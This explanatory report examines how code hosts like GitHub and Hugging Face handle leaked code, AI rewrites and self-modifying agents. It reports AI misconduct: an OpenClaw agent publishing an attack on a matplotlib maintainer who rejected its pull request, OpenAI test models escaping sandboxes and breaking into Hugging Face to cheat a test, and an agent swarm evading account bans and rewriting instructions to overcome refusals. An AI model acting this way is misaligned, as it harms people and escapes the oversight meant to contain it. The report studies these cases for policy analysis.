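Many of those repositories had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository on GitHub, which people fork for ordinary reasons, and the repository named in the notice was probably part of the same fork network. This could happen if someone forked the public repository and then pushed the leaked files to that fork, because GitHub would still link it to the public repository and all its other forks. One developer, known as Theo, lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the agent.

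Anthropic narrowed its takedown request to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That left 97 of about 8,100 removals in place, or 1.2%. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the takedown of legitimate forks "was not intentional" and that Anthropic had been working with GitHub to fix it.

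Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the notices against harmless forks illegal. That is hard to establish, because the DMCA provides for damages only when the sender knowingly makes a false claim, and Anthropic may have misunderstood which repositories were in the network.

The 1.2% is an imprecise estimate of the share of repositories that contained leaked code. Anthropic may have dropped its claim against some infringing forks because it hadn't checked them. But the widely repeated figure of 8,000 removed copies is clearly misleading. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) used it two weeks after the leak, when GitHub had already restored most of the repositories. Jenkins and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* refer to 8,100 notices or requests, but 8,100 was the number of repositories.

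### How much Claw Code copied

Jin made his version, Claw Code, with a program that coordinates the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claw Code passed 100,000 stars within a day. Freire described it as a translation of the entire codebase, but Jin wrote that he had ported the core features and that the Python version was not yet a complete replacement.

The early version of Claw Code seems to have reproduced Claude Code's outline more fully than its behaviour. It copied the names of the main subsystems and the lists of commands and tools. Most of the commands in Jin's instructions printed summaries of the port or listed its parts, and another compared the port with the leaked code if the user had a copy. Anyone who downloaded Claw Code that morning would not have got a working substitute for Claude Code.

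The developers later rewrote most of the project in the programming language Rust. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* explains how to build this version and give it tasks. Users need their own key for a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

By June 2026 the project had more than 193,000 stars and 109,000 forks, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). Its developers described it as closer to a public exhibit than a product and recommended other projects for real work, so the stars don't show how many people used it. Some of the early stars may have been for the leaked code, which Jin later removed from his repository.

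### Why copyright did not clearly cover the rewrite

Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not what it does. Anthropic could easily show that a repository contained its own files. For Claw Code, which is written in another language, it would have to show that the program had copied something copyright protects.

That would be possible. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) goes too far in arguing that copyright stops applying once someone changes the order of a program's operations. Courts also compare the structure and organisation of programs, as *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026) points out. A translation into another language can infringe if it keeps enough protected material.

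Jin described Claw Code as a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and another team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies legally cloned part of IBM's personal computer this way in 1984. The label doesn't fit Claw Code, because Jin had studied the leaked code himself and, according to Gregg and Koustenis, fed it directly to the AI.

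A Slashdot commenter described another rewrite that came closer to a clean room, in which one AI agent read the leaked code and wrote a specification, and a different agent wrote a Rust program from that specification. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI* raises the question of whether AI agents can serve as both teams. As of April 2026, no court had ruled on whether an AI-assisted rewrite could qualify as clean-room work.

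Measuring how similar the two programs are would help only partly. Reed Smith describes an AI rewrite of chardet, a Python library, that shared less than 1.3% of its code with earlier versions. But *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) argues that such a score can't prove that someone worked independently. An AI with access to the original can change nearly every line and still follow the same design.

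Anthropic's copyright is also uncertain. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and American copyright requires a human author. Freire argues that Anthropic could still own the parts that reflect its engineers' creative choices, such as how they selected and arranged the code. That argument could help Anthropic against Claw Code, which copied the outline of the original. But a court might decide that the outline was mostly functional, and copyright generally doesn't protect names and short phrases.

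If Claw Code did copy protected material, Jin could argue fair use. Freire thinks this defence is weak because Anthropic never meant to publish the code and a close rewrite could compete with its product. Anthropic might also have a trade secret claim, which doesn't depend on similar wording, but GitHub's DMCA procedure accepts only copyright complaints.

No one had sued over Claw Code by 8 April, and it was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April. None of these accounts mentions a notice from Anthropic against it, so its survival shows only that Anthropic had a much weaker case than it had against direct copies, not that GitHub would have rejected a notice.

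### Wand-Enhancer and GTA VI

In November 2026, GitHub also applied its rule for large networks to Wand-Enhancer, the program that unlocked Wand's paid features. A complaint about four files affected some 102,000 repositories, more than twelve times as many as in the Claude Code case. This takedown may still have been much more accurate, because users had to build the program in their own forks, so an ordinary fork would have contained the same four files.

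GitHub said it had contacted some or all of the owners before disabling anything. Van der Sar later checked the main repository, which no longer contained the files, and found that it had about 1,100 forks, around 1% of the earlier number. On 20 November the developer retired the project and directed users to an alternative that didn't advertise any way to unlock paid features.

Leonida, a project to run *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, lasted three days before GitHub disabled its network of 3,007 repositories. It appeared on 21 November, the day after someone distributed stolen files from the game's Xbox version, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down* reported that Leonida's Discord server, which had nearly 180,000 members, also disappeared.

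The three networks that GitHub disabled on 1 December held versions of a similar project called VIctory, about 7,100 repositories in all. Mubelotix complained that the notice against one of them had not identified any file containing the game publisher's source code. GitHub found too little information to support a circumvention claim but accepted other copyright claims. It did not explain those claims, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the takedown was accurate.

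### Speed, precision and lasting effect

GitHub can act quickly against thousands of repositories when a complainant gives it an address and a sworn statement. It disabled the Claude Code fork network within about a day and a half of the leak. Jin, working with AI, needed only a few hours to publish the first version of his rewrite. Even a host that answers complaints on the same day may be too late to prevent a rewrite like his.

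The number of repositories affected is weak evidence of how accurately a takedown targeted copies. Fork links identify copies fairly well when the network grew from the disputed project, as Wand-Enhancer's did, but poorly when someone has added the disputed code to a fork of a legitimate project. GitHub could reduce such mistakes by checking a random sample of forks before disabling a large network. If 98.8% of the forks in the Claude Code network had been harmless, a sample of ten would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

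The lasting effects also varied. Wand-Enhancer lost its developer and most of its forks, although the complainant's threat of legal action may have mattered as much as the removals. The Leonida takedown did not end interest in running the game on PCs, though it isn't clear whether the VIctory projects began before or after it. The leaked Claude Code files became harder to find, but Freire reported that decentralised sites were still hosting them. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that such sites, outside US jurisdiction, also hosted the AI rewrites, but the most popular rewrite was on GitHub.

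Anthropic's notice may still have been worth sending. Gregg and Koustenis explain that a trade secret claim depends partly on how promptly the owner tries to limit a disclosure. A takedown can therefore help in a later lawsuit even if many people keep the code.

A safety rule could also cover rewrites in Python or Rust, whoever owned the copyright, because GitHub would be banning the agent for what it does. But GitHub would have to recognise those rewrites without a copyright owner to identify the original and swear that the copies matched it.

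## Self-modifying agent projects and the rules that now apply to them

GitHub's terms of service and acceptable use policies don't mention self-modification. They may still apply to a self-modifying agent, depending on what the agent does and often on whether it runs on GitHub's machines or only has its code stored there.

### The parts of a self-modifying project

Such a project needs more than the kind of harness that leaked from Anthropic. Inbox-helper has a simple version of each part:

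- **A harness:** the loop, the tools and the prompt, which improve.py rewrites every night.
- **A model:** the one it downloads from Hugging Face. Other projects use a paid service.
- **A test of performance:** whether the owner throws away fewer drafts.
- **A store of earlier versions:** the Git history, if the owner saves each night's changes.
- **Computing power:** the owner's computer.

Research systems differ from inbox-helper mainly in that they test each new version on a fixed set of tasks and keep the old versions to build on. Inbox-helper replaces its files without checking that the new ones are better, so one night's changes could leave it unable to write a reply.

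### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own Python code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The first version of the agent could only run commands and view or replace whole files. Each cycle had these steps:

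1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Change the code.** The parent carries out the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent, its child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
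5. **Keep or discard it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice in step 1 is partly random. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets this weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all the agents. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, which can lead to better ones later. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

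Zhang and colleagues measured the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress using SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects on GitHub. Over 80 cycles, the share of problems it solved rose from 20% to 50%. The best human-designed, open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked solved 51% of the same 200 problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had added tools for viewing and editing selected lines, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and using a model to pick the best.

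In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. The changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the problems with the original harness and 59.5% with the final one.

One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing on SWE-bench is expensive. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) with time limits and restricted network access. The researchers also monitored the changes, and the archive let them trace every version back to its parent. They found no harmful behaviour. The model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, so it might have suggested hard-coding the answers, but the researchers checked the logs and code by hand and found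 no sign of this.

The agent could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### A stronger system from 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the archive and gave the agent more to learn from. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its failed attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the archive.

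Using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, the system improved from 41 of 60 SWE-bench problems solved (68.3%) to 47 (78.3%). An earlier method with the same budget reached 44. The three-problem difference could easily be chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few repeats to measure the variation. The gain was much larger on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the score rose from 50.8% to about 93%.

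This system's first agent already solved a larger share of its problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. Much of that difference probably comes from the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the scores of several such systems and the models they used. The models differ, so the scores alone can't show which method is best. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other systems, including one that rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

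The SWE-bench run took about 96 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It needed no paid AI service, so no model company could have stopped it by closing an account, as Anthropic could have done with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents ran in containers with no network access. Liu and colleagues advise against using the evolved agents without such controls, but anyone who downloads the code can ignore that advice. The code for both systems is on GitHub.

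### Changing the harness and changing the weights

Both systems changed only the harness, not the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this for later because training is expensive.

A moderator can read the changes to a harness line by line, but would have to run a retrained model to find out how it had changed. If inbox-helper retrained its model on its owner's corrections, the result might be a LoRA, which the owner would be more likely to share on Hugging Face than on GitHub.

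### Storing an agent and running it

GitHub stores the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, but Zhang and colleagues ran the agent elsewhere, so deleting the repository would not have interrupted a run. GitHub has much more power over an agent that runs on Actions, its service for testing and building projects, because it can stop the job that runs the agent.

GitClaw's readme describes it as "a self-improving AI agent that lives entirely in GitHub Actions". A user forks the repository and adds one secret credential. The agent then proposes improvements to the code as pull requests, which seven AI personas review.

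GitHub encourages people to run agents this way. Its Agentic Workflows feature, which runs coding agents in Actions, became generally available in late 2026, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). By default, the agent can only read the repository, and separate jobs with limited permissions make any changes. Those protections don't apply if the repository's owner gives the agent direct write permission. A ban on agents that edit their own repositories would therefore have to distinguish them from agents that GitHub's product lets people run.

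### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

An agent that runs elsewhere can still act on GitHub through an account. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

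The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for setting up personal AI agents. Each OpenClaw agent has a file named SOUL.md that describes its personality, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," according to Shambaugh in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent can therefore rewrite part of its own instructions, which makes it self-modifying even if it never changes the rest of its code.

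The operator came forward anonymously a few days later, according to a follow-up post by Shambaugh reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually replied to it in only five to ten words. The agent used models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

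Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that its operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an agent. The estimates are his alone, and he was the target, but he gives evidence for each. For example, the agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and produced long posts faster than a person could have written them by hand.

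It is much less clear whether the agent modified itself to be more combative or the operator set it up that way. The published SOUL.md included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator didn't know when they had appeared. Other lines contained spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record. The account then became inactive. Neither Shambaugh nor The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that GitHub suspended the account, so the operator probably stopped the agent.

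### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents can also attack the host itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for a way to cheat on the test. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this.

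Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew where the agents had come from. It found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces. On 20 July, OpenAI described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI paused that model. On 21 July, it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

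The agents in OpenAI's account escaped from a test but did not rewrite themselves. The account is still relevant to the experiments with self-modifying agents because those experiments also used a sandbox as their main safeguard. The Darwin Gödel Machine used much weaker models, and a sandbox that contained them might not contain a model like OpenAI's. An acceptable use policy would not have helped Hugging Face much, since the agents used other people's leaked credentials.

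### MuleRun's account of a self-revising swarm

MuleRun's *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a project that changed its own code and ran partly on GitHub's machines. The company provides AI agents that run in its cloud and gives new users free credits. The post claims that a man in the Philippines used hundreds of fake accounts to run a swarm of agents on those credits.

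The central agent, Cortex, ran on MuleRun. It edited the swarm's code in a GitHub repository, and GitHub Actions then ran the new version. Every three minutes, another job on Actions checked whether Cortex was still working. When Cortex's account ran out of credits, the job started a new Cortex on a different account, with notes from the previous agent. MuleRun counted 219 generations. Other jobs registered new accounts and assigned research tasks to as many as 50 agents at a time.

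MuleRun banned many of the accounts on 13 April. According to the post, within hours Cortex had cut the delay between registrations from ten seconds to five and removed references to the swarm from the agents' instructions, because about 70% of the agents were refusing to work. The swarm stopped only when no account had enough credits left. Its jobs on GitHub kept sending signals, and MuleRun mentions no action by GitHub.

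No independent account appears to confirm this story. The post is signed by an AI agent of MuleRun's "entirely fictional" security team, and it gives the number of platforms involved as 11 in one place and 25 in another. MuleRun also sells an assistant it calls self-evolving, according to VentureBeat's *MuleRun launches self-evolving AI workforce*, so it has a commercial reason to make self-improving agents sound impressive.

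The basic mechanism is plausible because GitHub Actions can run new code automatically and GitClaw advertises a similar design. The claim that Cortex made its changes while its owner slept needs better evidence.

### How the existing rules apply

The table shows how the current rules apply to a research prototype like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a popular assistant like OpenClaw, and a swarm like the one MuleRun describes.

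| Rule | Research prototype | Self-improving assistant | Swarm using false accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: human registration and machine accounts | No | Only if it registers itself or its owner has too many free accounts | Yes |
| GitHub: limits on automation and disruption | No | Only if it floods or harasses people | Yes |
| GitHub: malware | No | No, unless someone adapts it for attacks | Possibly |
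| GitHub: excessive use | Only if it runs on GitHub | Only if it runs on GitHub | Yes |
| Hugging Face: content policy | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it abuses Hugging Face's service |

GitHub's terms of service, which took effect on 27 April 2026, after the matplotlib and MuleRun cases, require a human to create every account. A person may set up a machine account for automated tasks but is responsible for what the machine does. Each person can have one free personal account and one free machine account. MJ Rathbun's operator could easily have complied with these rules. GitHub requires a valid email address for a free account but not a real name, so the person responsible can remain unknown to everyone the agent deals with.

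MuleRun found four GitHub accounts in the swarm. If one person held all four as free accounts, they exceeded GitHub's limit. The limit doesn't apply to the hundreds of other fake accounts, which were on MuleRun.

**Automation.** GitHub bans excessive automated activity, fake accounts and using its site to spread abuse on other platforms. The last ban would cover a swarm that used GitHub to register false accounts elsewhere. GitHub's policy *Disrupting the experience of other users* also prohibits empty or meaningless pull requests. MJ Rathbun's pull request was neither, since it proposed a real change in response to a real request. GitHub would have had a stronger case under its ban on harassment, which applies whether a person or a program wrote the attack. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on its test problems in a sandbox, which didn't require posting anything.

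GitHub's malware ban covers direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. A general coding agent has an obvious legitimate purpose, even if it changes its own code. The swarm is a harder case because GitHub counts overconsumption of resources as a technical harm, and MuleRun says that draining free credits through false accounts could be computer fraud in some countries.

The rule against excessive use is the one most likely to affect an agent that runs on GitHub. Under GitHub's product terms (2026), users may not use Actions in ways that burden its servers out of proportion to the benefit. On GitHub's own machines, they may use Actions only to produce, test, deploy or publish the project in the repository. GitHub can end jobs, disable repositories or suspend accounts.

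An agent that improves the code in its own repository fits those terms fairly well, because it is developing the project. A two-week run of the Darwin Gödel Machine might count as testing but could still be too great a burden. The swarm would clearly break the rule, since it used Actions to run a chat bot and send work to other companies' machines.

GitHub seems to enforce these terms. In *GitHub permanently banned my account for using Actions to validate VPN nodes*, shray88 reports losing an account in March 2026 after using Actions to collect and check free servers for bypassing internet censorship. This is only one user's side of the story, and the project did not involve self-modification.

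Hugging Face's content policy hardly applies to the two Gödel machines, which produced new harnesses but no new weights. If an assistant retrained its model and the assistant's owner uploaded the result, Hugging Face would judge the model by its content and purpose, as it does other models. MuleRun lists one Hugging Face access token among the swarm's resources, and using the token to exploit free computing could count as abuse of the service.

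Hugging Face could also use its clause on new developments in machine learning to restrict a harmless prototype simply because it modifies itself. GitHub would first have to identify a rule the prototype had broken.

### Removals for self-modification

There is no known case of GitHub removing or restricting a project because it modifies itself. The well-documented removals at Hugging Face and GitLab were for other reasons, such as deepfakes, copyright and exploits. But Hugging Face publishes little about what it removes, so an unreported case is possible.

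Two smaller hosts have begun to restrict the use of language models more broadly. Codeberg announced limits in July 2026, and SourceHut decided the following month to change its terms too. DeVault (2026) complains in *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs* that AI-written projects tend to waste computing time and are often abandoned, but says SourceHut's reasons are mainly political and ethical. A self-modifying agent writes much of its own code, so rules like these could exclude it without mentioning self-modification.

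## Whether hosts could stop the spread of self-modifying agents

Codeberg and SourceHut restricted AI-written projects on their own initiative. Several researchers and lawmakers want large hosts, or governments acting through them, to keep dangerous AI models and tools away from people who might misuse them. They worry mostly about biological weapons, hacking and sexual deepfakes. None of their proposals appears to include self-modification as a reason to act, so applying one to a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine would mean extending it.

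### Who wants hosts to act as gatekeepers

The mildest proposals leave the decision to the host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub could adopt terms for removing models that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Hugging Face's content policy already does much of this, and an uploader who disagreed with a removal would have to appeal to the host. Such terms fit self-modifying agents badly because they depend on a harmful purpose, and an agent like Inbox-helper changes itself every night to write better replies.

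*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle way between fully open and fully closed models, also says that distribution platforms share responsibility for safety. Gorwa and Veale call hosts a "regulatory access point". A government can easily find Hugging Face, even if it never finds the anonymous person who uploaded a model.

Other proposals involve checking the person who wants to use a tool. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier "know your customer" scheme for biological AI tools, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Research institutions and model hosts would share the work. The paper proposes this because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so filters that inspect requests and results miss new threats. Self-modifying agents pose a similar problem, because their current code doesn't show what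 they will become.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise ties access to a tool's level of risk and to checks on whether the user is legitimate. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024) described to the US government a version of this in which an independent organisation would grant access for specific, well-motivated research. On Hugging Face's own site, each model's developer decides whether to grant access.

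Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to decide which AI models to ban. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for a mandatory review of open and closed models and a ban on any that fail. The government would enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. MacCarthy asks for "adequate standards of public accountability" but doesn't describe an appeal process.

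Most of the measures proposed in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risks from open-weight models, would also apply only if the US government concluded that these models posed an unacceptable risk, for instance after standard tests of their dangerous abilities.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the companies that build or operate AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require top AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to Stan (2026) in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The switch would work on a company's own servers but could not easily stop inbox-helper, because it runs on downloaded weights.

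A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would involve federal courts, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, so a developer could presumably argue its case to a judge. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a separate bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A host that only stores an agent's code is probably neither a developer nor an operator, but one that also runs the agent might have to argue that it isn't an operator.

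Much of the technology industry opposes new limits on open weights. Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an open letter against them, SiliconANGLE reported, so GitHub's owner and Hugging Face's buyer have both publicly opposed new limits. They may still accept some safeguards. *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, quotes an industry letter that asked for continued access "with proportionate safeguards", and argues that these should be safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

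### How easily people can avoid a host

GitHub has more than 180 million users and Hugging Face more than 18 million. Huang says over 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. This wide use shows that the sites are convenient, but it doesn't show that people need them.

If GitHub removed inbox-helper, its developer would lose the search results, the bug reports and most of the people who might have found the project by chance. Somebody who already knew the name would need only one working copy, which could be on GitLab.com, a private server running GitLab's software, or a friend's laptop. So GitHub has much more power over an obscure agent than over a famous one. When GitLab removed the emulator Suyu, the developers had their own server running within days.

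Developers can also publish models elsewhere. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large model-sharing site in China. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*, and their developers could keep publishing them in China if an American host refused them. MacCarthy accepts that companies and computers outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers that both governments want to prevent. Without that cooperation, people could still download a model from a foreign site even if an American rule barred it from US hosts.

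Some users are already preparing for removals. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only site that preserves open models over BitTorrent. People join by invitation or application, and members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists. On 30 November 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models altered to remove their refusals.

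That is small compared with the 6,500 or more such models on Hugging Face in July. But on 1 December the originals of everything in the catalogue were still on Hugging Face without gates. Few people therefore had a reason to use the archive, though a large removal would give them one.

### Why weights are easier to control than a harness

A host's power also depends on which part of an agent it tries to restrict. The table compares illustrative sizes of 5 megabytes for a harness and 500 gigabytes for weights, roughly the size of a model with a trillion numbers stored at four bits each.

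| | Harness (5 MB) | Weights (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| One download at 100 megabits a second | Under half a second | About 11 hours |
| Data sent for 1,000 downloads | 5 gigabytes | 500 terabytes |
| Cost of sending it at 5 cents a gigabyte | 25 cents | $25,000 |
| Ways to pass on a copy | Email, chat, any free host | A large host, BitTorrent or a disk |
| Making a substitute | Hours, with an AI coding tool | A new and expensive training run |

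Replacing Hugging Face as the source of a very large model takes money or enough volunteers to share the load, whereas replacing GitHub as the source of a harness takes only a free account. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that people share published weights "globally in minutes". That is about right for sending 500 gigabytes between data centres with very fast connections, but a person at home would need longer.

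AI coding tools widen the gap between code and weights because they make code faster to rewrite. After the Claude Code leak, a developer published the first version of a rewrite within hours, and copyright did not clearly cover it. Nobody can rewrite weights that way. People can copy them or train them further, but anyone without a copy must start from another model.

Running a model also takes hardware. A person with 500 gigabytes of weights and an ordinary laptop can't do much with them, so a government could put pressure on cloud companies as well as on hosts, as MacCarthy suggests. That pressure would be less effective against smaller models, which need less hardware. The entries in the LibreAGI catalogue average only 28 gigabytes. The Mendel Gödel Machine used a model with 35 billion parameters, which takes up about 18 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a memory stick.

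But restricting weights is a poor way to restrict self-modification. The same model might run inbox-helper, mark homework and translate menus, and Hugging Face would have to remove it for everyone. The agent's owner could then switch to another model. Hosts can control the weights that make an agent capable more easily than the part that makes it self-modifying.

### Telling a self-modifying agent from ordinary software

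A moderator who reads every line of a coding agent's code may still be unable to tell whether people will use it to modify itself. Suppose the agent has a setting for the folder it may edit. It is an ordinary programming tool when a user chooses a website's folder, and a self-modifying agent when a user chooses the folder that holds the agent's own code. Both users would have downloaded identical files from GitHub.

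A scanner that looked for programs that overwrite and rerun code would flag plenty of ordinary software. A web browser downloads its own update and restarts. Some development tools generate code, test it and start again whenever a file changes. Programmers routinely use a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, to build the next version of the same compiler.

The scanner could also miss real cases. The code that changes an agent may not exist until the agent runs, because the model writes the command. OpenClaw agents can rewrite part of their own instructions partly because of a plain-English invitation in a text file. An owner can also keep improve.py on a private computer and publish only the other three files.

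A host could run the program and watch it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) does this for models that contain hidden malware, and found four real samples. One opened a connection that would let an attacker type commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the researchers reporting it.

That method works because a harmless model doesn't need to open such a connection, whereas agents edit files for many legitimate reasons. To test an agent, the host would also have to supply a model, some tasks and enough time. Inbox-helper changes itself once a night, so it would look like an ordinary email program in a ten-minute test at noon.

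The number of models makes moderation harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because they differ in design and new ones keep arriving. It notes that hosts like Hugging Face can struggle to find even models that break their existing rules. Searching by name is easy but imprecise. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with words such as "undress", "teen" and "realistic". The word "undress" is a strong sign of abuse, but "realistic" can also describe a model that generates landscapes.

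An invented example shows what happens when the targets are rare. Suppose GitHub has 1,000,000 agent repositories, and 1,000 of them are the kind it wants to restrict. Its detector catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

- correct flags: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- false flags: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- share of flags that are right: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

Even if a detector seemed very accurate, more than nine in ten of its flags would therefore be wrong. If GitHub automatically disabled every flagged project, it would disable 9,990 harmless ones and still miss 50 targets. If a person spent 15 minutes on each flag, the review would take about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of work for one full-time moderator, and new repositories would keep arriving during that time.

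GitHub could improve these odds by cutting the false-flag rate or by running a second test on everything the first one flagged. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, about half the flags would be right. With a second test that had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, both tests would probably wrongly flag the same browsers and compilers.

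Hosts could save work by ignoring obscure projects and reviewing only agents with thousands of users, which people could do by hand. They would still need to define a self-modifying agent, and "changes its own code" describes some harmless research and an agent workflow that GitHub's own product makes possible. Hosts would do better with a rule against conduct such as breaking into other people's systems or registering false accounts, most of which already breaks their rules.

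### Whether the hosts would want to

A broad rule would restrict the coding agents and open models that the hosts' owners profit from. Hugging Face would also lose a large part of its traffic if it had to drop Chinese models.

American hosts currently run little legal risk by leaving such agents up. A law like the Hawley-Murphy bill could raise that risk for companies that operate agents. It might make GitHub more careful about the agents it runs without much changing how it treats the code it stores.

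Developers can embarrass a host that restricts code, as they did when they reposted youtube-dl across GitHub. A ban on self-modifying agents would probably annoy more people, because many programmers now use coding agents every day and would wonder whether the ban covered theirs.

Payment companies have had more success in pressuring hosts. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from them, although its users then copied thousands of the models to Hugging Face. GitHub would be harder to pressure because its owner, Microsoft, earns most of its money elsewhere. Hugging Face would be harder to pressure under Nvidia's ownership for the same reason.

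Governments have the most influence when they give a clear order. GitHub took down Tornado Cash within hours of the US sanctions, but the Trump administration has hesitated to restrict Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its trade blacklist, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also discussed security warnings and limits on government purchases. As of October 2026, they had blacklisted none of the open-weight developers for copying American models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

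One reason for doubt is that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, as Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Uko also reported that critics expected a ban to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. A government could much more easily order hosts to remove one named agent after a serious attack, and most hosts would probably obey the same day.

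### Experts, casual users and careless operators

Removing code or a model can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone, because it can add time, effort or risk, and some people will then give up. How much this helps depends on whether the dangerous people are among them.

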